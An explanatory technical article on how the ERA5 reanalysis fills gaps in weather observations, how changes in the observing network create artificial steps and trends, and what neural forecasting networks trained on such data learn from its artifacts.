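# Training on data that models have filled in: how artifacts enter learned systems and how feedback loops form

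## What model-filled data are and why they are hard to recognise

ERA5 is an hourly record of the world's weather from 1940 to a few days ago, made by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) for Copernicus, the European Union's Earth observation programme. It gives temperature, wind, humidity and many other quantities on a global grid, with points about 31 km apart and 137 levels from the ground up to about 80 km. Most of those points never had an instrument, so a weather model supplied the values there. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) calls the result "maps without gaps". The downloaded file has a number in every cell and doesn't show which numbers are based on measurements.

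The gaps in the observations are large. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues report in the newsletter article *Global reanalysis* that ERA5 took in about 0.75 million observations a day in 1979 and about 24 million a day at the end of 2018. The public download site provides hourly data on a 0.25-degree grid of about 1.04 million points, at 37 pressure levels, so temperature alone has about 920 million values a day. That is nearly forty values for every observation of any kind in 2018 and more than twelve hundred for every one in 1979. The file is therefore not a table of measurements, although these ratios overstate how much is unknown, because temperatures an hour or a few kilometres apart are much alike and one satellite reading carries information about a deep layer of air.

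Since about 2022, ERA5 has also been used to train neural networks that forecast the weather. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one hour and predicts the state some hours later, and training adjusts the network until its prediction is close to the ERA5 value for that later hour. According to ECMWF's *Reanalysis* (2026), most of the AI weather models now available were trained on ERA5. Such a network can learn the errors of the model that filled gaps in the observations, as well as the weather itself. The same problem may arise with generated text, images and protein structures. Language models write part of the web text used to train later language models, and protein databases contain predicted structures as well as measured ones.

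### Terms and two symbols

An observation is a value measured in the world or, for text and images, an item that a person or a camera made. Infill is a value that a model supplied where no observation existed. Synthetic data are training examples that a model generated. The term usually refers to whole items, such as an essay or a picture, while infill refers to single values inside a record. An artifact is a pattern in the data that comes from the measuring or filling procedure rather than from the world. For example, ECMWF's documentation of ERA5 reports that near-surface wind speeds, mostly over low-latitude oceans, jump between 9:00 and 10:00 and again between 21:00 and 22:00 UTC. ECMWF processes the observations in 12-hour batches, and the jumps fall where one batch ends and the next begins, with no matching change in the actual wind.

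Forecasters start each forecast from an analysis, an estimate of the full state of the atmosphere at one moment. They obtain it through data assimilation, which means correcting a short model forecast with fresh observations. A reanalysis is a long series of analyses for past dates. According to the glossary of the American Meteorological Society, it differs from an ordinary analysis in that it is not produced in real time and uses the same model for the entire period. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) emphasises that a reanalysis turns sparse, irregular observations into a complete estimate at every time step. A reanalysis such as ERA5 therefore contains no raw observations, only estimates that observations influenced to varying degrees. Even at a grid point right beside a weather station, the value is a compromise between the station's reading and the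 model's forecast.

Two quantities help in reasoning about such data. The filled fraction f is the share of a data set that is infill, and the fill error c is the systematic error of an infilled value. If the observations are right on average, a share 1 − f of the set has an average error of zero and a share f has an average error of c, so the average error of the whole is

(1 − f) · 0 + f · c = f · c.

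If nine in ten cells are filled (f = 0.9) and the infill runs half a degree too warm (c = 0.5), the record is 0.45 degrees too warm. This calculation simplifies the case of a reanalysis, whose values lie on a scale between measured and modelled, so there is no sharp line for counting f. The error c also varies by region. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, reports that researchers checked four reanalyses for daily and extreme temperatures across the United States and found all four least reliable in the mountainous west.

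A large f does little harm to the average when c is small, and such a fill can be worth having. *HealDA* (2026) notes that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FengWu, three networks trained on reanalysis, beat ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast on most variables and lead times. These models would hardly exist without ERA5, because raw observations come at irregular times and places and from instruments that change over the decades. The need for reanalysis is less certain now than it was a few years ago. ECMWF's *Machine learning opens new opportunities for global reanalysis* describes a network that was trained on observations alone and then reconstructed the weather of 1981 to 2022 in a single working day. Its errors in upper-level wind are close to those of ERA5 at equal resolution, but its grid spacing is about 112 km and its hurricanes are too weak.

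Leaving the gaps open can also bias a record. Weigel, Bumberger and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for AI-Ready Data in Earth and Environmental Science* that sensors may fail under extreme conditions. A record with no infill can then contain too few of the storms and heatwaves that a user cares about.

### Conditional infill, free samples and model labels

Models supply training data in three ways, which differ in what connects the output to the world. The first, conditional infill, estimates a missing value from the observations around the gap, and ERA5 is the standard example. The true value existed even though nobody recorded it, so every estimate has a definite error, which could be measured if a record such as a ship's log turned up later.

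A free sample has no such true value behind it. CASCADE's *Using machine learning based weather model emulators to quantify weather extremes* describes how statisticians estimate the odds of very extreme rain and heat from huge ensembles generated by AI emulators of weather models. The ensembles contain storms that never took place, so no measurement can contradict any one of them. A critic can only check whether such storms turn up as often as they should. The typical fault of free samples is a wrong frequency, such as too few rare events. A story that a language model writes from a short prompt is also a free sample.

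The type of model does not decide between the two. In *Benchmarking Generative Models for Near-Surface Data Assimilation on Real Station Observations* (2026), a generative model trained on ERA5 turns readings from scattered weather stations into a full map. This is conditional infill, because the readings constrain the map. *Reconstructing Carbon Monoxide Reanalysis with Machine Learning* (2026) is closer to the boundary between them. Its network learned from past years how a carbon monoxide reanalysis differs from a plain model simulation, then corrected the following year's simulation to stand in for lost observations. The estimated quantity has a true value on a real date, but the estimate is tied to that date largely through another model's output.

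When a model labels data, the item is a real observation and only the label comes from the model, as when a classifier labels a real photograph "cat". Errors are therefore wrong labels on genuine items. Weigel and colleagues ask for documented quality control of such labels, which people often add long after the data were collected. This separation between item and label does not hold in weather forecasting, where the network learns to predict a later state of the same fields it receives as input. Infilled values from the same source therefore appear in both the input and the target.

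### A single pass and a loop

In a single pass, one model fills the gaps and a new model learns from the result, with no further rounds. Errors from the filling procedure can then enter the new model. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026) traces one such error to ERA5's assimilation step, which pushes temperatures over Ethiopia too high at 06:00 UTC on about 7% of dates. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's forecasting network, had learned from a record containing these false warm spells. Christensen and colleagues found them by comparing GraphCast's six-hour forecasts with ERA5, and where the two disagreed, ERA5 was wrong. An error in the training data therefore does not have to reappear exactly in the network's output.

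This case is a reason to be careful with the stronger claim in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (2026) that AI systems inherit and reinforce the biases of older numerical models through a "model-of-a-model" dependency. One round of training is enough for a system to inherit those biases. Reinforcing them also requires either a network that exaggerates what it learned or a further round of training. The dependency alone does not show that either has happened.

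In a loop, the new model helps to make the next data set. *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025) describes a small, deliberate loop. Analyses made with SPEEDY, a physics-based model of the atmosphere, were used to train a hybrid of SPEEDY and machine learning. The hybrid then served as the forecast model for new analyses of the same training period, and was retrained on those. The reasoning was that a better model yields better analyses, from which the next version can learn more. So a feedback loop is not a defect in itself, but it does make c partly a product of training, whereas in a single pass c is fixed before training begins. Each round of the loop may shrink or enlarge c. Where the rounds run on free samples, researchers call the bad outcome model collapse, a loss of accuracy or diversity from one generation of models to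 the next.

ERA5 itself is not part of such a loop, because its physics-based forecast model dates from 2016 and predates all these networks. But everything needed for a loop now exists. *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) notes that many AI systems for producing analyses learn to reconstruct a reanalysis such as ERA5. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) criticises earlier networks as "emulators of reanalysis products" that keep the old biases. Its own network was trained on a combination of real observations and reanalysis, and the analyses that network made are available as a public data set. Training the next version of the network on those analyses would close the loop.

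### How the record of filling gets lost

ECMWF keeps some information on where ERA5 relies on its model. Alongside the main record, it runs ten slightly different versions of the assimilation, and the Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* recommends the spread among them as a guide to where observations dominate and where the model does. But the spread is a separate product, so anyone who downloads only the main record does not get it. It is also available only every three hours instead of every hour, and at half the resolution. ECMWF warns that the spread's numerical values are overconfident and that, except for sea surface temperature, it represents only random error, so it gives no estimate of c.

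Files can also lose basic information about where their data came from. For the most recent months, ECMWF publishes preliminary data and later overwrites them with final data. If a download in netCDF, a common file format for gridded data, contains only one of the two, the file does not show which one it is. Weigel and colleagues want remaining gaps flagged, "not silently filled", and they object to an existing checklist for AI-ready data that asks only whether all gaps have been filled. A data provider can pass that check by filling gaps without recording which values were filled. The loss is worse in a feedback loop, because once a network's output circulates in the same format as older records, later users can no longer tell the two apart.

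In *Reanalyses in the Age of Machine Learning*, an essay on the curation of data sets, Abel, Thompson and colleagues (2026) argue that the word "reanalysis" is part of the problem. It suggests one standard of evidence for everything in the file, whereas observations constrain some variables far more tightly than others. In effect, each variable has its own f and c. In ERA5, satellites and balloons supply many readings that bear on air temperature, but rainfall totals come only from the short forecasts and have no analysed version. The download site still lists them together with the analysed variables. Potential evaporation is a more extreme case. ECMWF reports that a bug makes it far too low over deserts and forested areas, and no measurement of it enters ERA5 to correct the error.

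Abel and colleagues also object to how broadly the name "reanalysis" is used. They would reserve it for data sets that explicitly blend observations with a model through data assimilation, and they call other products that use the name "reanalysis-adjacent". ERA5-Land seems to belong in the second group, because ECMWF makes it by running a land-surface model on weather from ERA5. So does the "CW3E 2-km reanalysis", which comes from a regional weather model run over western North America with ERA5 as its driver, unless that run assimilates observations of its own. *West-WRF AI 2-km* (2026) uses this product as the training reference for a forecasting network. Two physical models have therefore shaped the network's training data, although the name "reanalysis" implies only one.

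Abel and colleagues also see a growing distance between the people who make reanalyses and the people who use them. *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (Martin and Lin, 2026), an interview study with 18 forecasters and meteorologists, similarly reports that many of the teams behind the first wave of AI weather models had no meteorologist and treated weather as essentially a time-series problem. This distance shows in *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators* (2023), which tells machine-learning readers that a reanalysis "maintains temporal consistency" because its numerical model never changes. The model does stay fixed, but the instruments change, which is why the Climate Data Guide warns of non-physical trends in ERA5.

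Testing on fresh data may not reveal what is hidden in the file, because the test data usually come from the same source. *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), a comparison of AI weather and climate models, requires every entry to train its AI part on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and scores all results against ERA5, including those for the held-out decade of 2015 to 2024. Its organisers acknowledge that observations poorly constrain some variables and some climate trends in ERA5. Suppose that ERA5 is too warm by c somewhere in both periods. A network that has learned this error gets a perfect score there, while one that predicts the true temperature gets an error of c.

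*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) repeats the scoring against ECMWF's operational analyses as a partial check, with broadly consistent results. But those analyses come from a later version of the forecasting system behind ERA5, so this check also misses any error that the two versions share. A feedback loop makes such errors harder to detect. If a model helps produce both its next training set and its next test set, its scores can improve while the model and the data diverge from the actual weather in the same way.

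## How a reanalysis fills gaps, and how a changing observing network leaves false trends

A reanalysis fills gaps by repeating a short procedure, which ERA5 runs twice for each day of more than eighty years of weather. A weather model runs forward a few hours from the last estimate of the atmosphere, called the analysis. Its forecast, called the background, is a complete state of the atmosphere, including places without instruments. The assimilation system then computes what each instrument would have read if the background were correct, and subtracts that value from the actual reading to get the departure. The system moves the background part of the way towards the observations to produce a new analysis, from which the model makes the next background.

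For one temperature at one place, the correction is

analysis = background + K × (observation − background).

K is the gain. If the background is 10 degrees, a thermometer reads 12 and the gain is 0.25, the departure is 2 degrees and the analysis is 10.5 degrees. The analysis equals the model's value when the gain is 0 and the thermometer reading when the gain is 1.

The best gain depends on how large the errors of the two sources usually are. If σb is the typical random error of the background and σo that of the observation, the expected squared error is smallest with

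K = σb² / (σb² + σo²).

According to Hersbach and colleagues, ERA5 assigns the thermometer on a weather balloon (a radiosonde) an error of 0.61 K (kelvin, equivalent to degrees Celsius for differences) at a pressure of 500 hPa, roughly 5.5 km up. If the background had the same error there, the gain would be 0.5. Several independent instruments in the same air have a smaller combined error than one, so the gain rises as the network grows. The formula accounts only for random errors and assumes that neither source has systematic errors. Both sources do have them, and these systematic errors cause the false trends.

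In the full system the gain is a very large matrix, because one reading also corrects values around it. How far the correction reaches depends on the background error covariance, a statistical description of how the model's error at one point is correlated with its errors elsewhere. *Global stratospheric temperature bias and other stratospheric aspects of ERA5 and ERA5.1* (Simmons, Soci and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the tropical Pacific at 10 hPa, about 30 km up. The correlation between temperature errors falls to about a third over 260 km under one of ERA5's settings, and over 425 km under another. Corrections also pass between variables. For instance, satellite images of drifting water vapour improve the analysed wind, because the wind moved the vapour. The background is left unchanged beyond the reach of any observation, but even there it may carry information from instruments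 upwind that the model took in hours or days earlier.

### What happens in a 12-hour window

ERA5 uses a method called 4D-Var, the fourth dimension being time. It handles observations in two windows a day, from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC and from 21:00 to 09:00. Within each window it looks for the starting state x from which the model's run through the following twelve hours best fits the observations at the times when they were made, without moving too far from the background. In simplified form it minimises

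J(x) = (x − background)²/σb² + Σ (observation − H(x))²/σo²,

where H runs the model to the time of the observation and computes what the instrument would read. With a single observation of x itself, the minimum is exactly the gain equation above. The advantage of the window is that a reading taken in its tenth hour can correct the state in its first. The minimisation works at reduced resolution and repeats three times, with a full-resolution model run after each round. A forecast from nine hours into the window, at 18:00 or 06:00, then supplies the background for the next one.

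Air temperature two metres above land comes from a separate, simpler scheme that interpolates station readings every hour, using those taken up to three hours before or after. Many stations report only every three hours, and Hersbach and colleagues warn that analyses for the hours between may have systematic biases. The false warm spells over Ethiopia are also in this temperature field.

ERA5's model stays fixed, but the daily number of observations grew about thirtyfold between 1979 and 2018. Hersbach and colleagues report that the largest group throughout was satellite radiances, the raw radiation measurements from which the system infers temperature and humidity. New generations of satellite sounders arrived in 1998 and 2002. Large quantities of radio occultation data, used to infer temperature from the bending of GPS signals as they pass through the atmosphere, followed in 2006. Each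 addition raised the gain, the weight given to observations relative to the model's forecast, in some part of the analysis.

### How a better network produces a false step

Suppose that the observations are right on average, but the model drifts warm by m in each cycle and otherwise carries its error forward unchanged. Call the bias of the analysis e. The next background then has the bias e + m. The observations remove the share K of it, which leaves (1 − K)(e + m). After enough cycles the bias stops changing, so

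e = (1 − K)(e + m), and therefore e = (1 − K)m / K.

With a drift of 0.1 K per cycle, the steady bias depends on the gain as follows.

| Gain | Bias of the background (m/K) | Bias of the analysis ((1 − K)m/K) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 K | 0.9 K |
| 0.2 | 0.5 K | 0.4 K |
| 0.3 | 0.33 K | 0.23 K |
| 0.5 | 0.2 K | 0.1 K |
| 0.8 | 0.125 K | 0.025 K |

If new satellites raise the gain from 0.1 to 0.5, the analysis cools by 0.8 K although the real temperature has not changed. This false change has the opposite sign to the model's error, so a model that runs cold produces false warming when the network improves. At a gain of 0.5, the distance to the new level halves with every cycle. With two cycles a day, only 0.0125 K of the 0.8 K is left after three days, so a monthly record shows a sudden jump. If the gain rises slowly over many years, the same error looks like a trend.

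Raising the gain from 0.1 to 0.2 removes 0.5 K of error, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 removes less than 0.1 K. The largest false steps should therefore occur where coverage was poorest before it improved, and later additions to a good network should have little effect. The fill error c from the first section thus depends on the date, even though the model never changes.

Assuming that errors persist unchanged overstates the bias at low gain, because the bias would then grow without limit as the gain approached zero. A real model run without observations settles into its own climate, which may be wrong by a degree or two but no more. If only 90% of the error survives from one cycle to the next, the steady bias is 0.47 K at a gain of 0.1 and 0.09 K at 0.5, and it levels off at 1 K with no observations. The false step is then 0.38 K instead of 0.8 K, with the same sign.

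ERA5's energy budget is evidence that its model drifts. In the steady state of the simple calculation, observations push the analysis by −m in every cycle and the model undoes the push during the next forecast. Hersbach and colleagues found that ERA5's short forecasts lose about 5.6 watts per square metre from the atmosphere. They put the real imbalance at about 4, because a calculation error causes part of the loss even in a run without observations. Apparently the assimilation keeps adding energy that the model deposits at the surface. The loss is larger in earlier decades, which the simple calculation doesn't predict because it holds m constant. Hersbach and colleagues call for a detailed study of the causes.

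### Instruments with biases of their own

A new instrument can also shift the record if it is biased. If the observations in the calculation above have a bias b, the steady bias of the analysis becomes (1 − K)m/K + b. The analysis takes on all of b, whatever the gain, because every cycle pulls it further towards the biased reading. Where biased and unbiased instruments measure the same air, the analysis takes on b in proportion to the biased instruments' share of the weight, and it drifts as that share changes.

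Thermometers on commercial aircraft are an example of how a changing observing network can create a false trend. They read about 0.2 K too warm on average at cruising heights. They became much more numerous around 1999, which caused ERA-Interim, the reanalysis that preceded ERA5, to warm at those heights. If the weight given to aircraft data rose from 10% to 60% of the total, the false warming would be 0.1 K, which is large compared with a typical climate trend per decade.

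ERA5's main defence is variational bias correction. The system sorts observations into groups, such as all readings from one type of aircraft or one channel of one satellite instrument, and gives each group a small formula for its bias. The simplest formula is a constant. For satellite channels, the formula also includes the viewing angle and properties of the air below. 4D-Var then adjusts the bias formulas and the state of the atmosphere in the same minimisation, and carries the estimated biases over to the next window.

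A departure alone doesn't show whether the observation or the model is wrong. If a satellite channel reads 1 K above the background, the satellite may be 1 K too warm or the model 1 K too cold. The method therefore needs anchors, which are observations the system accepts without estimating a bias for them. ERA5's anchors include radio occultation data and one high-sounding satellite channel. Balloon temperatures, which ECMWF corrects beforehand by a separate method, also serve as a reference. Strong anchors allow the correction to identify the instrument's error, but when they are weak, the model becomes the reference and the system adjusts accurate satellite data to agree with a wrong forecast.

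After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, volcanic particles warmed the lower stratosphere. ERA-Interim's model did not include these particles, so it forecast ordinary temperatures. Simmons and colleagues explain that the assimilation then treated part of the real warming as a new fault in the satellite instruments. ERA5 includes the particles in its model, and its record more closely matches the warming that balloons measured.

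With aircraft reports corrected, ERA5 mostly has a smaller warm bias near 200 hPa than ERA-Interim had, but some of the bias remains. In low-resolution tests for 2007 to 2015, ECMWF compared runs that used the full data with runs that used no aircraft reports and almost no satellite radiances. Using the full data raised temperatures by several tenths of a degree over regions with dense air traffic, such as the United States and Europe.

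### The cold lower stratosphere of 2000 to 2006

The best-explained artificial jump in ERA5 came from a change in settings. Part of ERA5's background error covariance is a fixed estimate that ECMWF prepared in advance. ECMWF first made this estimate for the modern observing network, but it gave unacceptably poor results for 1979. ECMWF therefore made a second estimate from 1979 conditions and used it for dates up to the end of 1999. From 1 January 2000, ERA5 uses the modern estimate.

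The modern version has shorter correlations, which suit a dense observing network, but in 2000 the lower stratosphere didn't yet have one. Each balloon reading now corrected a smaller region, and the effective gain fell across large areas. The model runs cold at these heights, so the analysis became colder. The satellite data couldn't prevent this because the balloons no longer firmly anchored the satellite bias correction. The correction followed the cold model instead, and the system wrongly treated the satellite readings as too warm. From mid-2006 there were enough radio occultation data to constrain the temperature, and most of the bias disappeared.

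ERA5 also assumes a larger error for stratospheric balloon measurements than ERA-Interim did, 1.28 K against 0.98 K between 30 and 70 hPa. In the simple calculation the steady bias equals m·σo²/σb², so this change alone would multiply it by (1.28/0.98)², or about 1.7. But it can't be the main cause of the step, because ECMWF reran the years 2000 to 2006 with the older covariances and the same balloon errors, and the result fits the balloons about as well as ERA-Interim does. ECMWF released this rerun as ERA5.1 in May 2020. It is a supplement, so users who want it have to substitute it for those seven years themselves.

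The lower stratosphere in ERA5 is too cold in those years, as ECMWF documents in its account of ERA5.1. Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) instead call this a warm bias in *AIFS-SUBS*, which describes an ECMWF network for forecasts up to six weeks ahead. The confusion may come from higher levels. The model's error changes from cold to warm at around 20 hPa (roughly 26 km), and above that the same switch of covariances raised ERA5's temperatures by about 3 K at 5 and 7 hPa, though it lowered them by about 3 K at 1 hPa. The mistake doesn't affect the network's training data, because Schloer and colleagues took all levels from 300 hPa upwards from ERA5.1 for the affected years.

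The temperature error also affected humidity. Air enters the stratosphere mainly through the cold layer at the top of the tropical troposphere, which freezes out most of its water. ERA5 made that layer too cold, and its stratospheric water vapour drops suddenly at the start of 2000. ERA5.1 has more water vapour and no such drop. But it corrects only this fault, and Simmons and colleagues still regard global temperatures in the upper stratosphere as problematic for all but the most recent ten years or so. In the first half of 1979, for example, data from the satellite channel that constrains the highest levels were missing. ERA5 inherited its model's warm bias there, which was several degrees larger than ERA-Interim's, and its temperatures dropped abruptly when the data began.

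Other jumps arose because ECMWF produced different periods of the record in parallel and joined them afterwards. Hersbach and colleagues found few significant jumps at the joins in the troposphere and stratosphere, apart from the one in 2000 and some in stratospheric humidity. Jumps at the joins are common in the mesosphere, where there are no observations, and in deep soil, which takes years to settle. Otherwise the effect near the ground is small, as ERA5 and ERA5.1 are nearly the same in the lower and middle troposphere.

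### Snow, Antarctic temperature and rain

Snow closely follows the pattern of the simple calculation. In *Temporal stability of long-term satellite and reanalysis products to monitor snow cover*, Urraca and Gobron (2023) compared ERA5 with 527 ground stations in the Northern Hemisphere from 1950 to 2020. They dropped stations that don't represent the surrounding grid cell, mostly on coasts and in mountains, which left 387. They computed ERA5's yearly bias at each station and measured a step as the change in bias from the four years before it to the four years after.

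ERA5's model has too much snow on the ground, probably because it produces too much snowfall. The excess shrank each time ERA5 added new snow observations. Between 1977 and 1980, when it took in its first satellite data and snow-depth readings, the bias in snow depth fell by 19% at Russian stations, 24% at stations in the United States and Europe, and 50% in Canada. In 1991 and 1992, ERA5 began to use more stations in Russia and China, and the bias fell by a further 18% at the Russian stations, with no similar drop outside Eurasia. In 2003 and 2004, it began to use a satellite map of snow cover, treating any snow on the map as 5 cm deep. This mainly changed the dates on which snow arrives and melts. The bias in the length of the snow season fell by 16% outside Russia and Canada, but by less than 2% at Russian stations.

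Together these steps look like climate change. For the middle half of the Russian stations, ERA5's snow season was 5 to 25 days too long in 1950 and 2 to 11 days too short by 2020. Real snow cover is also retreating, so the artifact exaggerates a true trend. Urraca and Gobron found that most of the artificial changes they identified are larger than the real ones. By the end of the period, ERA5 used readings from 313 of the 527 stations. The correction is strongest at those stations, so the steps are probably smaller between stations. Further increases in the number of snow observations around 2001, 2011 to 2015 and 2019 left no visible step, as expected when the gain is already high.

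The same comparison includes ERA5-Land, which uses no snow observations directly. Its bias declines gradually, without sudden steps, but since 1992 it has been clearly less accurate than ERA5 despite its finer grid. Adding new observations as they become available improves the estimates for each year but makes it harder to compare years.

In Antarctica, ERA5's model is too cold, and improvements in the observing network produced false warming. In *Major Artifacts in ERA5 2-m Air Temperature Trends Over Antarctica*, Bromwich, Ensign and colleagues compare ERA5 with a reconstruction that extends monthly readings from 15 long-running stations to the whole continent. From 1958 to 2022, ERA5 warms by 0.21 ± 0.13 °C per decade and the reconstruction by 0.07 ± 0.05 °C, so ERA5 shows about 0.9 °C more warming over the whole period. The cause seems to be a cold bias of about 1 °C in the model, which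 abundant satellite data over the Southern Ocean reduced from 1979. For 1979 to 2022, the trends are 0.08 ± 0.12 and 0.05 ± 0.08 °C per decade, a difference well inside either margin. The difference is much larger in the southern summer, when ERA5 warms by 0.22 °C per decade and the reconstruction by 0.02 °C.

The reconstruction isn't wholly independent of ERA5, because it uses ERA5's spatial patterns to extend the station readings. But Bromwich and colleagues obtained very similar results with patterns from an American reanalysis, and comparing ERA5 directly with station readings supports the same conclusion. At five coastal stations in East Antarctica and on the Ross Sea, ERA5 and the thermometer readings converge around 1979. In the interior and on the Antarctic Peninsula, ERA5's long-term trends are reasonably reliable.

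At two coastal stations, Belgrano and Novolazarevskaya, the false warming continued up to 2022. One possible reason is quality control. ERA5's terrain may be hundreds of metres too high there, which makes the background several degrees colder than the station. The system rejects a reading that differs from the background by more than three times the combined expected error, so it may have rejected correct readings for years. As the background warms, more readings pass the test and the gain at that station rises from zero. Accepting correct readings after years of rejecting them can create a false warming trend.

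Rain is a less clear case. A change in the observing network can affect a reanalysis's rainfall only indirectly, through humidity, temperature and wind. Reanalyses typically take in no rain-gauge readings, so gauges offer an independent check. *Evaluating long-term trends in annual precipitation*, by Lussana, Cavalleri and colleagues, compares ERA5 with two gridded gauge records, one for the Alps and one for Italy, both already corrected for breaks caused by moved or replaced gauges. Between 1940 and 2010, ERA5's annual totals rose relative to the gauges by about 11% in the Alps and 10% in Italy. The two gauge records drift apart by only about 3% where they overlap, so errors in the gauge records can't explain the rise.

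The excess grew until 1970, shrank until about 1995 and then grew again. Lussana and colleagues noticed that these turns roughly match when ECMWF changed the background error covariances. They say they have no direct evidence for the link, since testing it would require rerunning ERA5. Part of the drift might also reflect a real gain in detail, because ERA5 with better observations can place small areas of heavy mountain rain that a smooth gauge map misses. In *A Temporal Consistency Analysis of Long-Term Precipitation Trends in ERA5*, Cavalleri, Lussana and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to Fennoscandia and found a similar divergence before 1970, including in Norway, so the drift itself is well established in these regions.

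### Can reanalyses support climate trends?

In *Can climate trends be calculated from reanalysis data?* (2004), Bengtsson, Hagemann and Hodges tested the question on ERA-40, an ECMWF reanalysis that preceded ERA5. Its lower atmosphere warmed by 0.14 K per decade from 1958 to 2001, but the trend fell to 0.10 K per decade after they allowed for changes in the observing system. Water vapour after 1979 rose about twice as fast as the warming could explain. An apparent increase in the energy of the winds vanished once they corrected for the arrival of satellites in 1979.

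In *Reanalyses suitable for characterizing long-term trends* (2010), Thorne and Vose doubted that reanalyses built to give the best possible weather map for each day could also give reliable trends. They called for reanalyses designed for climate, using more homogeneous observations. Dee and colleagues replied in 2011 that this judgement was too harsh on newer products. ERA-Interim already had variational bias correction, and its near-surface temperature trends agreed well with records made from station data alone. They thought it better to correct the biases of observations than to lose the information in them.

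The evidence from ERA5 supports parts of both positions. Dee and colleagues were largely right about global temperature. Hersbach and colleagues compared four reanalyses from three centres and found small differences in the troposphere from 1979 onwards, with consistent warming in all four. These products share many observations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate measurements would be, but ERA5's correction of aircraft data also removed much of a known false warming. The results for snow, Antarctic temperature before 1979 and Alpine rain support Thorne and Vose. Bias correction can't help with these as it does with a faulty satellite, because the problems come from the model's own error and from changes in the amount of data constraining it.

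Which side of the disagreement is right depends on whether enough trustworthy observations existed throughout the period to constrain the particular variable in the particular region. Where they did, the gain was high from the start and the trend is usable, so there is no single answer for all reanalysis trends. The Global Climate Observing System, an international programme that sets requirements for climate records, provides a more practical standard by limiting how much the systematic error may change per decade. The limit for snow depth is 10 mm. At the step of 1977 to 1980, about 11% of the Russian stations and none of the Canadian stations met it in winter.

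### Reanalyses that use fewer observations

One response is to deliberately leave out most of the data. ERA-20C, which covers 1901 to 2010, uses only surface pressure and winds over the sea, because ships and land stations measured both throughout the century. CERA-20C adds ocean temperature and salinity and models the ocean and atmosphere together. ERA-20CM uses no atmospheric observations, only sea temperatures, sea ice and outside influences such as greenhouse gases and volcanic particles. Its weather on any given day is therefore invented, though its long-term climate can still be realistic. Lussana and colleagues compared all of them with the same gauges for 1940 to 2010.

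| Product | Average difference from gauges, Italy (mm per year) | Drift, Italy (mm per decade) | Drift, Alps (mm per decade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | +50 | +12 | +17 |
| CERA-20C | −90 | 0 | −3 |
| ERA-20C | −271 | −7 | −6 |
| ERA-20CM | −278 | +3 | −10 |

Italy receives about 962 mm a year in the gauge record, so ERA-20C misses more than a quarter of the rain. Much of the shortfall comes from its coarse grid, which has a spacing of about 125 km, against 31 km in ERA5, and flattens the mountains that force moist air to rise. CERA-20C has no significant drift in either region, but ERA-20C drifts in the Alps by more than chance would easily explain. Using only a few types of instrument does not keep the number of readings constant, since pressure reports also became more frequent over the century.

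Sparse input reduces a reanalysis's accuracy most at higher altitudes. CERA-20C's temperature estimates for 1971 had low uncertainty only in the lower atmosphere of the tropics and the northern mid-latitudes, judging by the spread among its ten parallel versions. ERA5, which used balloon data for that year, had low uncertainty throughout the northern troposphere and lower stratosphere. For a network that learns to forecast tomorrow's weather from today's, that accuracy probably matters more than a steady average, and a reanalysis like CERA-20C would be a poor replacement for ERA5.

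A run of the same model without assimilation can still serve as a control, and both Lussana and colleagues and Cavalleri and colleagues recommend producing one alongside a future reanalysis. If the climate of the model-only run stays level while the full reanalysis jumps, the observations probably caused the jump. But the model-only run has errors of its own, and it can't show whether new observations removed a bias or introduced one. It would also add to the cost of an already expensive project.

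### ERA6

ECMWF is now producing ERA6, the successor to ERA5. *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, by Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, gives late 2027 as the expected release date for the first part, which covers 2007 onwards. ECMWF is producing the record in ten-year pieces, each taking slightly more than a year. In summer 2026, the pieces starting in 2007 and 2017 were running, and those starting in 1987 and 1997 were due to follow within months. The finished record will reach back to at least 1950, on a 14 km grid.

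Several changes in ERA6 address the faults described above. *From ERA5 to ERA6* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2026) names systematic model errors in the stratosphere as a known problem that ERA6 handles better, through weak-constraint 4D-Var. Ordinary 4D-Var treats the model as perfect within each window, while the weak-constraint version also estimates the model's drift and removes it. If the estimate is m′, the steady bias in the simple calculation becomes (1 − K)(m − m′)/K, so an estimate that catches 80% of the drift also makes the false step 80% smaller. For dates before 2007, a neural network corrects the stratospheric temperature bias, so ERA6, unlike ERA5, will contain corrections from a trained network.

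ECMWF also recovered satellite data from as early as 1969 and corrected old balloon records again, which should raise the gain in the decades where it was lowest. Soil conditions will come from one continuous data set instead of the fresh starts that caused jumps in ERA5, and each ten-year segment will have a year to settle before its data are used. But observations will still be far denser for 2020 than for 1960, and weak-constraint 4D-Var acts only in the stratosphere, so any model drift that remains below it can produce a false trend.

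## What neural networks learn from a filled weather record

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, which measures how far its outputs are from the target values. For GraphCast and many other weather networks, the loss is the average squared error against ERA5. Such a network reproduces artifacts in ERA5 that can be predicted from its input. If an artifact cannot be predicted from the input, the network instead adds a small part of it to every forecast.

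This follows from a short calculation. Suppose that the network receives the state of the atmosphere x and forecasts the temperature six hours later as g, while ERA5's value for that hour is y. Many states in the training data resemble x too closely for the network to distinguish them, and each has its own y. If ȳ is the average of these values, the average squared error is

average of (y − g)² = variance of y + (ȳ − g)².

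The forecast doesn't affect the variance, and the second term is smallest when g = ȳ. The best forecast is therefore the average target, even if no target had that value.

Now let the true temperature be T, and let an artifact add s to ERA5's value in a share p of the cases. The average target is then

ȳ = T + p·s.

If the artifact occurs every time, p is 1 and the network learns it in full. If an artifact of 3 K occurs in 7% of cases, the best forecast is always 0.21 K too warm. This small daily error, known as hedging, reduces the error on days when the artifact occurs. A network that always forecast the true temperature would have an average squared error of 0.63 K² because of the artifact, and hedging reduces that only to 0.59 K².

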